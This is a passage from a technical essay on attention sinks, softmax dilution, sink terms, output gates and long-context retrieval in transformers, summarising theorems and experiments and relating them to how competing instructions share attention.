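This causes trouble at the trigger, where the head has to copy those same tokens. Ran-Milo shows that there must be two ordinary tokens that differ in just one number and both have tiny value vectors, and places each in turn before the same trigger. The correct outputs differ by half the difference between the two tokens. The head's outputs can differ only in how much of the trigger's own value vector they include, so at least one of them is wrong. To avoid this, the head has to ignore ordinary tokens at non-trigger positions. After the trigger appears, it must also ignore the trigger, whose value vector can't be small, so it can attend only to the first token.

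Ran-Milo then replaces softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of visible tokens after the first. In this construction, a score is one if the query comes from the trigger and the key from any token but the first, and zero otherwise. If the trigger is at position j, each of the j − 1 tokens it has to average gets a weight of 1/(j − 1), which gives exactly the required output. At all other positions every weight is zero, so the output is zero without a sink. The divisor doesn't depend on the scores, so raising one token's score doesn't lower the other tokens' weights, and there is no mechanical competition.

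According to Ran-Milo, the argument for the sink theorem works for softmax and for any other attention rule in which the weights always sum to at least some positive constant and adding a token never raises another token's weight. A learned sink term in the denominator, as in gpt-oss, breaks the first condition, because the weights on the real tokens can all fall to nearly zero.

### More layers and more heads

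For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must, at some non-trigger position, put almost all its attention weight on the first token. To prove this, Ran-Milo tracks the token at position 2, which can attend only to itself and the first token. If no layer puts almost all of this token's attention on the first token, the token keeps a weight of at least ε on itself in every layer, so at least a fraction ε^D of its original content remains after D layers. The earlier argument about the trigger then applies.

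With ε = 0.1, that fraction is 0.0001 after four layers and 10⁻³² after 32. The proof requires the model's largest error to be less than a tenth of that, and no practical network computes that precisely. The proof also uses only position 2, so it doesn't rule out a deep model whose only sink is at a position where the head has just one other token to attend to.

Both theorems assume one head per layer, and the first theorem fails with two. Suppose two heads have opposite value matrices that both map the first token to zero. At non-trigger positions, both heads spread their attention evenly, so their outputs cancel and the layer outputs zero without a sink. At the trigger, one head attends evenly to all the tokens after the first and outputs their average, while the other attends to the first token and outputs zero. This other head uses a sink only at the trigger, where the theorem doesn't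 require one.

Ran-Milo also trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens. In 1,000 test sequences with the trigger at position 8, a one-head softmax model put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position, with little variation between sequences. A ReLU model did the task about as well but put almost no weight on the first token. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads each, all four heads formed strong sinks. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads each, every layer had at least one strong sink, but one head in the last layer put almost no weight on the first token. The ReLU versions of these larger models had no sinks.

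The experiments tested models that the proofs don't cover. The larger models had several heads per layer and residual connections, and even the one-head models were much less accurate than the first theorem requires. Ran-Milo stopped training when the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01, but for 16 tokens and a sink weight of 0.9, the constants in the proof require an error below about 0.00002. A tighter proof might allow larger errors, but the multi-head models formed sinks even though they could in principle have cancelled their heads' outputs instead. Something about training may therefore favour sinks even when the task doesn't require them.

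### Sinks as a product of training

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, propose such an explanation. They reduce a head to its output o, the weighted average of value vectors, and let training adjust every score and every value vector directly. The loss depends only on o, so a solution that spreads its attention over many tokens can be exactly as good as one that attends to a single token. They then ask which solution gradient flow reaches. (Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.)

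Let uᵢ measure how strongly token i's value vector pushes the output in the direction that reduces the loss, and let ū be the average of these numbers weighted by attention. During training, token i's score changes at a rate proportional to

wᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

This follows from the earlier formula for how a head's output responds to a change in one score. Meanwhile, uᵢ grows at a rate proportional to wᵢ. A token that helps more than average gains attention, which makes its value vector grow faster and increases its lead.

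Suppose two tokens each have an attention weight of 0.5, and u, which measures how much a token pushes the output in the right direction, is 1.0 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The average is 0.9, so the first token's score rises in proportion to 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.9) = 0.05, and the second's falls by the same amount. The second token loses attention because its u is below average. Tokens can therefore compete during training even when they all push the output in the right direction.

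Varre and colleagues prove that with logistic loss, the two-class version of the loss used to train language models, the token with the initial lead keeps it and eventually receives all the attention. This can be slow, because the guaranteed decline of the other weights depends on the logarithm of training time. With squared error, the gradients fade sooner, so attention becomes more concentrated but generally doesn't collapse onto one token. In their simulations, replacing softmax with separate sigmoid or ReLU functions removed the effect, because these functions don't link the tokens through an average.

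The result explains attention sinks if many positions need the same output and the same token starts ahead at all of them. It doesn't explain why that token is usually the first in the text, because in this model any token that starts ahead can win. Causal attention may be the reason, because the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. The model is also very simple. It involves no text, and the proofs assume that the gradient always points along one target direction, which Varre and colleagues acknowledge may not happen in practice.

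They also trained transformers on a classification task in which every token reveals the correct class, so any pattern of attention would work and the head never needs to switch off. Yet changing a single token could easily flip the answer of a one-layer, one-head softmax model. The effect gradually disappeared with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. This supports the idea that softmax training favours concentrated attention even when the task doesn't require it, although these tokens carry useful content and so aren't sinks.

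A second experiment is harder to interpret. Varre and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to complete a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the sequence, then counted the heads that put more than 90% of their attention on the sequence's first token where the surrounding tokens were random. Attention rules with positive, normalised weights produced more of these heads than the same rules without normalisation. Both explanations predict this, because a head that detects repeated pairs has none to detect among random tokens.

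The one-head models in Ran-Milo's experiments fit the necessity account better than the training account. Ran-Milo trained them with an ℓ2 loss, which is closer to the case where Varre and colleagues predict only partial concentration, but the models' sinks were nearly total. For the multi-head models, I give the training account more weight because the task didn't force a sink at non-trigger positions. The two accounts are compatible, and on either one, a head may give a token little attention for reasons other than irrelevance.

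### Why long contexts dilute attention

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that softmax attention can't stay focused as the number of tokens grows, provided the scores stay within fixed limits. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. A token gets the most weight when it has the highest score and all the others have the lowest, and the least when this is reversed. With n tokens, every weight therefore satisfies

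exp(−Δ)/n ≤ wᵢ ≤ exp(Δ)/n

Since Δ is fixed, both limits fall to zero as n grows. Dividing all scores by a fixed number, called the temperature, before the softmax changes Δ but not the conclusion.

They then show why a transformer's scores would have such limits. The vocabulary is finite, so the input vectors come from a finite set. Continuous layers map a bounded region to another bounded region, and attention only averages vectors, so its outputs stay within the same bounds. Queries and keys therefore stay bounded however long the text is, and so do their dot products.

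Veličković and colleagues call this effect dispersion. The weights shrink as the input gets longer, but they need not become equal. A token whose score is 5 higher than another's keeps 148 times its weight at any length.

How soon the limit matters depends on Δ, the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a head. Veličković and colleagues measured this gap in each head of two Gemma models, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion one. At a temperature of one, a head with a gap of 5.69 can't give any of 4,000 tokens more than about 0.07 of its attention. A sink with a weight of 0.9 would need a gap of about 10.5, so most heads probably had no strong sink in this test.

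The largest gaps were 14.78 and 32.74. With a gap of 14.78, a token could keep half the attention until there were about 2.6 million other tokens, and with a gap of 32.74 the theorem has no practical effect. Dilution is inevitable as the number of tokens grows without limit, but some heads may never attend to enough tokens to come near that limit.

They also trained a one-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 89.7% on 128, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Lowering the temperature when attention became too spread out raised accuracy on 1,024 items only to 57.7%. Part of the problem is that the wrong item gets the highest score more often in larger sets, and a sharper softmax can't correct that.

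### How large a lead a token needs

Suppose one relevant token has a score g higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens, which all have the same score. Its attention weight is

w = exp(g) / (exp(g) + n − 1)

To keep a share p of the attention, it needs a lead of

g = log(n − 1) + log(p / (1 − p))

The second term is constant for a given share, so the required lead grows as log n, increasing by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in context length.

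| Tokens in view | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |

The added text doesn't have to contradict the relevant token or concern the same subject.

*Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) contains a short proof that a logarithmic lead is enough even when the other tokens' scores vary. If each of N irrelevant tokens scores at least log(N/ε) below the relevant one, their combined weight is at most ε. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) shows that, against the worst possible distractors (irrelevant tokens that compete for attention), a lead that grows more slowly than log n can't guarantee the relevant token a fixed share.

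Real distractors are rarely the worst possible, and their scores vary widely. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) compares distractor passages that resemble the relevant one with those that don't, in the small share of heads that retrieve information. When 1% of the distractors were similar passages, they scored 8.0 higher on average than the dissimilar ones. One similar token then gets as much attention as about 2,980 dissimilar ones. In a context with 128,000 distractor tokens, that 1% would get about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors.

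Long contexts can also hurt retrieval because, among many tokens, a few are likely to have unusually high scores by chance. Park (2026), in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, separates this from the effect of the number of tokens alone, using an idealised model where the distractors form groups with random, correlated scores. Repeating a passage ten times multiplies its unnormalised weight by ten, and subtracting log 10 from each copy's score exactly cancels this. But this correction doesn't remove the advantage of a token that scores far above the rest of its group. Park proves that the relevant token still needs a minimum signal after the correction, even if someone chooses the temperature after seeing all the scores.

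*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same as the text grows, but not that the scores are bounded. It shows that the number of top-scoring tokens needed to hold a given share of the attention is then a fixed fraction of the total. For example, if the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the top-scoring 24% or so of the tokens hold 90% of the attention, which is about 2,400 tokens out of 10,000.

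These results depend on every token getting some weight. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) analyse α-entmax, a family of attention rules that give exactly zero weight to tokens whose scores fall below a threshold. They show that an added token always takes weight from the others under softmax, but under α-entmax does so only if its score is high enough. In one version of α-entmax, for example, tokens with scores of 1.0 and 0.8 get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and adding a third token with a score of 0.3 changes neither weight. Under softmax, adding that token would lower the first two weights from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.43 and 0.35.

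Averaging over several softmax heads doesn't prevent dilution either. Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) prove in *DashAttention* that the average disperses if each head's scores are bounded. An average of α-entmax heads can stay concentrated if the number of tokens with non-zero weights grows slowly enough. However, the sink theorem still applies to α-entmax, which meets both of Ran-Milo's conditions because its weights sum to one and a new token never raises another's weight.

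### Where the assumptions fail

Dilution affects sinks as well. To hold 0.99 of the attention, a sink must score 11.5 higher than the other tokens when there are 1,000 of them, and 16.1 higher when there are 100,000. If the scores are bounded, the sink must eventually lose its share as the sequence grows, and the head will start copying ordinary tokens when it should output nothing. This is consistent with Ran-Milo's result, which fixes the sequence length before setting the required accuracy. But if the tokens' content is bounded, the two results together imply that no single softmax head can do Ran-Milo's task at every length.

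The assumption of bounded scores is reasonable for many designs, but not all. ALiBi, a position scheme that Vasylenko and colleagues use in some of their models, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the token's distance. If the penalty is 0.5 per token and the scores are otherwise equal, the newest token gets about 0.39 of the attention however long the text is, because the weights of distant tokens shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. Multiplying all scores by log n, an earlier proposal that Veličković and colleagues mention, instead violates the assumption of a fixed temperature. It lets the gap between a token's score and the others grow with the context, but neither method ensures that the right token has the highest score.

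The sink theorem's assumption about worst-case error is probably the hardest to carry over to language models. Training a language model reduces its average error, which can be very low even if a head gives the wrong output on rare inputs. A head in a large model also doesn't have to output exactly zero when it has nothing to do, because later layers can ignore or cancel a small constant output.

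The proof also assumes that the first token has no content and that the required output is zero. Fu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B suggests that this often fails outside heads with strong sinks. The theorem shows that an off state can force a sink, but not how many of the sinks in a real model exist for that reason.

None of these theorems concerns goals. Ran-Milo's task uses random numbers as its content, the model of Varre and colleagues has no input text, and the dilution results apply to any text. The theorems don't show where a trained model's scores come from, so they can't rule out arbitration.

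But they limit what dilution can explain when two instructions conflict. Suppose instruction A's score is 5 above the background and B's is 4 above it. Their weights are 0.49 and 0.18 among 100 tokens, and 0.015 and 0.005 among 10,000, but A always has about 2.7 times B's weight. The ratio check described earlier therefore also works when an experimenter adds neutral padding. The model's behaviour could still change, because both instructions now contribute less to the residual stream and a habit from training may outweigh them.

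## Models trained with and without the sum-to-one constraint

Ran-Milo's small models formed sinks under softmax and none under ReLU attention, but the task was designed to require an off state, which ordinary text may not. Several teams have therefore trained matched language models on ordinary text, changing the normalisation and keeping the rest as similar as they could. These experiments are the most direct test of whether the constraint causes sinks and dilution. They are weaker evidence about competition between instructions, because a design can remove the sinks and leave the competition in place.

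### Softmax against sigmoid

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention, averaged over test sequences of 64 tokens.

Some of the models use a sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), instead of softmax. It turns each attention score into a weight between zero and one independently of the other scores, so the weights don't have to sum to one. Raising instruction A's score in such a head leaves instruction B's weight unchanged, so the head has no mechanical competition.

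Replacing softmax with sigmoid changes both the function's shape and the normalisation. To separate the two effects, Gu and colleagues also trained a model that applies the sigmoid and then divides the weights by their sum.

| Function applied to the scores | Weights sum to one | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
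| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |

The sigmoid model has sinks when its weights sum to one and almost none when they don't. The counting method doesn't explain this difference, because the researchers divided the unnormalised model's weights by their sum when counting sinks, and only then. A head that gave most of its total weight to the first token would still have been counted.

The result held in models with 1 billion parameters, where 45.1% of heads had a sink under softmax and 2.5% under unnormalised sigmoid. The validation losses were 3.07 for softmax and 3.10 for sigmoid. Varre and colleagues later compared two 7-billion-parameter models that another team had trained with matching hyperparameters and compute. The softmax model was again more prone to sinks.

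The constraint alone is not enough to produce a sink, however. Softmax models that Gu and colleagues trained on much less text formed no sinks. With an attention rule that allowed negative weights, sinks appeared in only 0.2% of heads despite a form of normalisation, perhaps because a head can then output nothing by letting the tokens' contributions cancel.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes a 152-million-parameter model that kept softmax but rescaled each head's output to a standard size. This substantially reduced the model's sinks, even though the attention weights still summed to one. The paper attributes sinks to a discrepancy in variance, but the volume-control identity described earlier suggests a simpler reason for the reduction. Rescaling cancels the factor 1 − w_sink, so a sink can no longer shrink the head's output and has no use.

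### Somewhere else to put the weight

If heads use the first token as an off switch, they should stop using it when given a better one. Gu and colleagues tested this by keeping softmax and adding one learned key to each head, with a value vector fixed at zero so that attention to the key contributed nothing. Sinks on the first token disappeared, and the extra key received more than 0.3 of the attention in 73.3% of heads, with almost no change in loss. Adding a learned value vector without a key had little effect, leaving sinks on the first token in 17.5% of heads.

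They then fixed the extra value vector at something other than zero and made it longer from one model to the next. In one series, the share of heads that used the extra key fell from 73.3% to 1.5%, and the share with a sink on the first token rose from zero to 25.9%. This is good evidence that training selects a sink because it is harmless. It also suggests that many more heads can use an off state than the 18.2% with first-token sinks.

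The null option described earlier, which adds a constant of 1 to the softmax denominator, is a simpler version. It is equivalent to an extra token whose score and value vector are both zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss instead adds exp(b), where b is a number that each head learns in training. Unlike the score of Gu and colleagues' extra key, b does not depend on the query.

A learned sink term turns out to be ordinary softmax followed by a gate. Write Z for the sum of the real tokens' exponentiated scores. Token i's weight is then

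w′ᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (Z + exp(b))

Multiplying and dividing by Z splits this into two factors:

w′ᵢ = [exp(sᵢ) / Z] × [Z / (Z + exp(b))]

The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight wᵢ. Dividing the top and bottom of the second factor by Z gives 1/(1 + exp(b − log Z)), which is the sigmoid of log Z − b. Therefore

w′ᵢ = wᵢ × σ(log Z − b)

Fu and colleagues derive the same identity and show that it also holds for an ordinary first-token sink, with the first token's score replacing b and Z computed over the other tokens.

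A learned sink term, like any null option, multiplies every real token's weight by the same number, so the ratios among those weights don't change. The ratio check therefore works in gpt-oss as it does in a plain softmax model.

B loses somewhat less in absolute terms, because boosting A raises Z, which opens the gate. The next table shows the fourfold boost from the earlier example, where A, B and the rest of the text have unnormalised weights of 1, 1 and 2. B's effective weight is its attention weight multiplied by any gate.

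| Design | B before | B after A's boost | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.250 | 0.143 | 43% |
| Constant of 1 in the denominator | 0.200 | 0.125 | 38% |
| Learned sink term, exp(b) = 4 | 0.125 | 0.091 | 27% |
| Softmax with an output gate at 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.071 | 43% |
| Unnormalised sigmoid | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0% |

Only the last design removes the competition. The learned sink term reduces it by an amount that depends on how much attention the sink receives.

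A fixed b also suppresses the head's output less as the context grows. Suppose exp(b) is 100 and every token has an unnormalised weight of 1. With 100 tokens the gate is at 0.5, so half the head's output gets through. With 10,000 tokens the gate is at 0.99, so nearly all of it does, even though none of the added tokens is relevant.

### Output gates

An output gate does the same job outside the softmax. The model computes a number between zero and one from the residual stream at the query position and multiplies the head's output by it. This number isn't computed from the attention scores, so it can be near zero no matter how many tokens the head can attend to.

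*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), by Qiu and colleagues, tested many placements of such gates in models trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) quote its main figures in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*. A 15-billion-parameter model gave the first token 46.7% of its attention, averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer. With a separate gate on each head's output, the average fell to 4.8%.

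Some gates worked less well. A single gate shared by all the heads left 30.1% of the attention on the first token, a gate that did not depend on the input left 36.4%, and a gate on each token's value vector left 29.7%. The value-vector gate has the same setting whichever position is attending, so it can't shut off a head's output at one position and not at another. These results suggest that heads stop using the sink only when each head's output can be reduced separately at each position.

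The gated model no longer has an attention sink, even though its attention weights still sum to one. Gated models are therefore the clearest counterexample to treating sinks as a measure of competition.

Removing the sink might even increase competition between instructions. In the earlier example, the same boost to A reduced B's weight by 3% with a large sink and by 43% without one. Whether this happens in real gated models depends on which tokens receive the attention that the first token loses. The fall in the first token's share from 46.7% to 4.8% doesn't show which tokens those are.

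Fu and colleagues compared plain softmax, a learned sink term and output gates more evenly, training each from scratch at 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters. Both modified designs beat plain softmax on the average of ten benchmarks at every size, but only by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. At 2 billion parameters, the averages were 45.5 for plain softmax, 46.4 for the learned sink term and 46.3 for gates. At 0.6 billion parameters, the gated model had a slightly worse validation loss than the plain one.

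They explain the gains by arguing that a first-token sink constrains the geometry of a head. Queries have to stay close to the first token's key, and the other keys have to stay away from it, which leaves less room to distinguish between ordinary tokens. Two-dimensional plots of queries and keys fit this account. But a gate also adds a nonlinear step between the values and the output matrix, which Qiu and colleagues consider one of the two main reasons gating helps, so a better benchmark score can't be credited to the missing sink alone.

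In all three designs, a few heads ended up contributing most of the output while many others contributed almost nothing, and the imbalance grew during training. Training therefore produces low-output heads whether the mechanism for turning them off is a token, a learned number or a gate.

### Retrieval from a million tokens

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested dilution separately in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B to find the relevant document among all those in its context. Each document has a random four-digit code, and the model answers a query by generating the code of the document it selects. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about 950,000 tokens for MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions and passages.

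On MS MARCO, the model's first answer was right for 95.8% of queries with 500 documents, 43.8% with 2,500 and 0.2% with 10,000. Attention cannot account for all of this decline, because the accuracy of a conventional retriever built from the same base model also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%. That retriever turns each document into a vector and compares it with the query separately, so its documents never share a softmax. Its accuracy presumably fell because a larger collection contains more near-misses. Attention might explain the remaining gap between 20.2% and 0.2%.

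Gollapudi and colleagues looked for the cause in layer 19, where the model starts to determine the first digit of its answer. They split the layer's attention output into the part from the relevant document and the part from everything else. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the relevant document's share of the output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the length of the whole output vector fell by only 36%. Nearly all of the remaining output came from the wrong documents.

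They call this attention dilution and consider it the main bottleneck, but in their own breakdown the larger collection explains only part of the drop in attention. In that layer's six retrieval heads, the relevant document's attention weight fell from 0.82 to 0.002, a drop of 7.94 in log-odds. A collection 20 times larger would by itself cause a drop of log 20, or 3.00. The other 4.94 came from the relevant document's scores falling relative to those of the other documents.

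By the ratio check, shared normalisation in these heads accounts for well under half of the drop. The rest probably comes from changes in their query vectors. In this model, a document's tokens can attend only to that document, so its keys stay almost the same however many other documents are present. The query's tokens attend to the whole collection in every layer, so dilution in earlier layers would change the information they gather, and therefore the query vectors computed in layer 19. If so, the effects of the shared sum accumulate through the residual stream, and no single head's attention weights show their full size.

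The researchers tried three remedies. One was a learned sink term. Another multiplies every attention score by c·log N, where N is the number of documents and each layer learns its own c. If the relevant document scores g higher than each of the others, multiplying by c·log N turns its advantage from exp(g) into N^(cg), and its weight becomes roughly

w ≈ 1 / (1 + N^(1 − cg))

When cg is above 1, the weight grows with the collection instead of shrinking. With 10,000 documents, the weight is about 0.86 if cg is 1.2 and 0.14 if cg is 0.8. The scaling therefore helps a document much only if its lead is already large enough.

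The third remedy was sparse attention. At layer 16 the model ranks the documents by their attention scores, and from layer 17 only the top 256 enter the softmax. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the first answer was right on MS MARCO and on HotpotQA, whose questions need two documents.

| Model | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 500 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
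| Unmodified | 95.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 0.5 |
| Learned sink term | 96.5 | 2.5 | 95.0 | 1.0 |
| Log N scaling | 95.5 | 16.5 | 96.5 | 56.8 |
| Sparse attention | 96.0 | 18.8 | 98.2 | 78.5 |
| Scaling and sparse attention | 95.5 | 20.5 | 97.5 | 72.5 |
| Conventional retriever | 95.5 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 79.5 |

(These are the values in the paper's results table. Its text gives slightly different ones for three of the cells with 10,000 documents, by 2 points at most.)

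The gate identity predicts the learned sink term's failure, since a gate can't change the relevant document's weight relative to the others. The researchers trained with the sink term and switched it off for the tests, but switching it back on raised accuracy on 10,000 MS MARCO documents only from 2.5% to 2.8%.

Sparse attention seems to provide the clearest evidence for dilution, because it reduces the number of competitors and keeps the strongest ones. Some of the improvement could also come from giving the later layers a familiar number of documents, since the shortlist size, 256, matches the number the model saw in training. Testing several shortlist sizes above and below 256 would help separate the two effects.

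Log N scaling doesn't have this problem, since it keeps all the documents in the softmax. It raised the relevant document's attention weight at layer 19 only to 0.019, yet accuracy rose from 0.2% to 16.5%. A small weight can evidently be enough to determine an answer, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring influence from attention weights.

Dilution also appeared in SmolLM2-360M, a smaller model from another family. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same MS MARCO test, but outsiders can't inspect its attention. The conventional retriever declined similarly, so the score alone is weak evidence about the mechanism.

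### What current models use, and what nobody has yet measured

Like the open models named earlier, Qwen3.6 has output gates. But a model's design alone doesn't determine how it behaves once trained. Fu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4's sink term doesn't absorb all the surplus attention, and that the first token can still receive a substantial amount.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 departs further from plain softmax. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention, which stores the text in a fixed-size memory and has no attention weights that sum to one. The other 24 use softmax attention with output gates. In a linear layer, a better match between the query and one token doesn't reduce what the layer reads from another. But the memory is finite, older content decays, and a correction step removes stale content before the layer writes something new. One instruction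 could therefore weaken the stored trace of another without a sum-to-one constraint and without the model arbitrating between them.

Kimi K3 also uses a softmax in its Attention Residuals, which replace the running sum of layer outputs with a weighted average of earlier blocks' outputs. The weights sum to one, so a larger weight for one block leaves less for the others. An experimenter who froze only the attention between tokens would miss this competition. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* reports that first-token sinks were stronger in a version of Llama 3.2 1B converted to this design, and that adding null options to both the token and block softmaxes and linking the two reduced the sinks.

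Rizwan and colleagues trained four models with about a million parameters each on sequences of 96 tokens. Their measurements stop at 768 tokens, although their paper's title refers to million-token contexts. For Kimi K3, they propose a protocol with thresholds fixed in advance, such as less than 5% of attention on the first token at every length, but they had not yet run it.

They acknowledge that their comparison of gates was inconclusive. The softmax model gave the first token 31.6% of its attention on average and the gated model 26.1%, but this share ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three training runs of the softmax model alone. The gates had also barely learned to close, with an average setting of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model.

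A control experiment in the same paper is more informative. Its softmax models normally had to predict the next token at every position as well as answer a question at the end. When the researchers trained the same architecture on the final answer alone, attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, with closely matching results across all three runs. Both versions had the sum-to-one constraint, so the sink seems to depend on having to produce an output at positions where there is little worth reading. However, the models got only about a third of answers right, when returning any value from the text would score a quarter. The result may therefore not carry over to models that have learned their task well.

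None of these experiments gave a model two conflicting instructions. They measured sinks, loss, benchmark scores and retrieval, and the retrieval study tested whether models could pick out relevant documents, not which instructions they followed. Most of what a test of conflict would need already exists. There are matched softmax and sigmoid models with 7 billion parameters, and Gu and colleagues fine-tuned their 1-billion-parameter sigmoid model without instability. One could train a matched pair to follow instructions, give each model conflicting instructions A and B, then strengthen B and measure how far compliance with A falls.

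If compliance fell equally in both models, the effect would not depend on the sum-to-one constraint, but as with frozen attention, this would not establish arbitration. If compliance fell only in the softmax model, the cause could be mechanical competition or arbitration through attention scores that the sigmoid model never learned. Separately trained networks can differ in what they have learned as well as in how they normalise, so the comparison would need support from interventions within a single model.

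## Measurements of attention in trained language models

Recording the attention weights of a trained model takes much less compute than training matched pairs of models, and it works on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The recordings show where the sinks are and how much attention they leave for the rest of the text, but they are weaker evidence about what that attention does.

### How a failing cache revealed the sink

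A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the conversation. A sliding window limits the cache by keeping only the most recent tokens. Guangxuan Xiao tried this as an intern at Meta in the summer of 2023. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, models that had been writing coherent text produced nonsense once the first few tokens left the cache. Plots of Llama 2's attention showed that most layers attended heavily to those tokens. Xiao called them attention sinks, after the graph theory term for a node with incoming connections but no outgoing ones.

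*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) measured how dropping the first tokens from a model's cache affects its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. With line breaks in place of the first four tokens, perplexity was 5.60, so the content of those tokens hardly mattered.

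The next table shows perplexity on a longer text for different numbers of initial tokens kept in the cache. The total cache size is the same in each row.

| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

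Only Llama 2 needed more than one token to recover. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models spread the sink over several tokens when their training texts have no consistent first token.

Xiao and colleagues explain the collapse by the loss of the sink's term, which makes up most of the softmax denominator. If the sink held 0.9 of a head's attention, removing it multiplies every other weight by ten. The ratios between the remaining tokens don't change, but many heads that had added almost nothing to the residual stream now each add a vector about ten times as long. They also proposed that the sum-to-one constraint causes sinks, which Ran-Milo later proved for one task.

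With the first four tokens kept in the cache, several models ran stably over 4 million tokens, but they couldn't use anything that had left the cache. In a long chat run this way, only the first few tokens of a developer's opening instruction would remain, yet an attention plot would still show a bright column where the instruction began.

Researchers had already seen similar patterns in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, where many heads attend to separator tokens and full stops. They suspected that this let a head do nothing.

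### Two heads that switch on and off

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. They compare this to an "if-else" statement in a program. In the text they plotted, the beginning-of-sequence token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

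Suppose the sink's value vector has a length of 0.1 and the apostrophe's has a length of 5. With 0.95 of the attention, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.095, while the apostrophe contributes one of length 4.75, which is 50 times as long, although the weights sum to one in both cases. Moving attention from the sink to the apostrophe therefore displaces almost no content.

Whether a head contributes can depend on the kind of text. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head active if it contributes substantially to the residual stream and dormant if it doesn't. In Llama 2 7B, head 25 of layer 16 uses the first token as a sink on Wikipedia articles but attends to other tokens on code from GitHub. When Guo and colleagues set the head's output to zero, the model's predictions became much worse on code but barely changed on Wikipedia articles.

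This last step is an intervention, and it is the reason to believe that the head is idle on prose. The attention maps, which came from three samples of each kind of text, were only suggestive. Guo and colleagues chose this head because the condition that switches it on is easy to describe, and they report that many other heads switch on and off in subtler ways.

In layer 24 of OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the first token and the full stop of a prompt of two short sentences together took between 90% and 100% of the attention for most of training. Researchers appended 128 random tokens to the prompt, one at a time, and recorded the attention scores at the added token. The scores of the first token and the full stop varied far less than those of the other tokens.

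A sink with a nearly constant score works much like the learned sink term in gpt-oss. Its score acts as a threshold that an ordinary token's score must exceed for that token to get more attention than the sink. A head like the one in Llama 2 might therefore become active and move attention away from the start of the text because a user's message contains code, whether or not the message conflicts with the developer's instruction.

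### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also protect the network as a whole from what they call over-mixing. Attention moves each token's vector towards a weighted average of the others, and over many layers the vectors can become too alike to be useful.

Suppose two tokens have values of 0 and 1, and every layer moves each of them a quarter of the way towards the other. The gap between them halves at each layer, and after ten layers it is 0.001. If a sink absorbs nine tenths of the exchange, each token moves by only 2.5%, the gap shrinks by 5% per layer, and 0.60 of it remains after ten. (Real layers also add new information, so this exaggerates the danger.)

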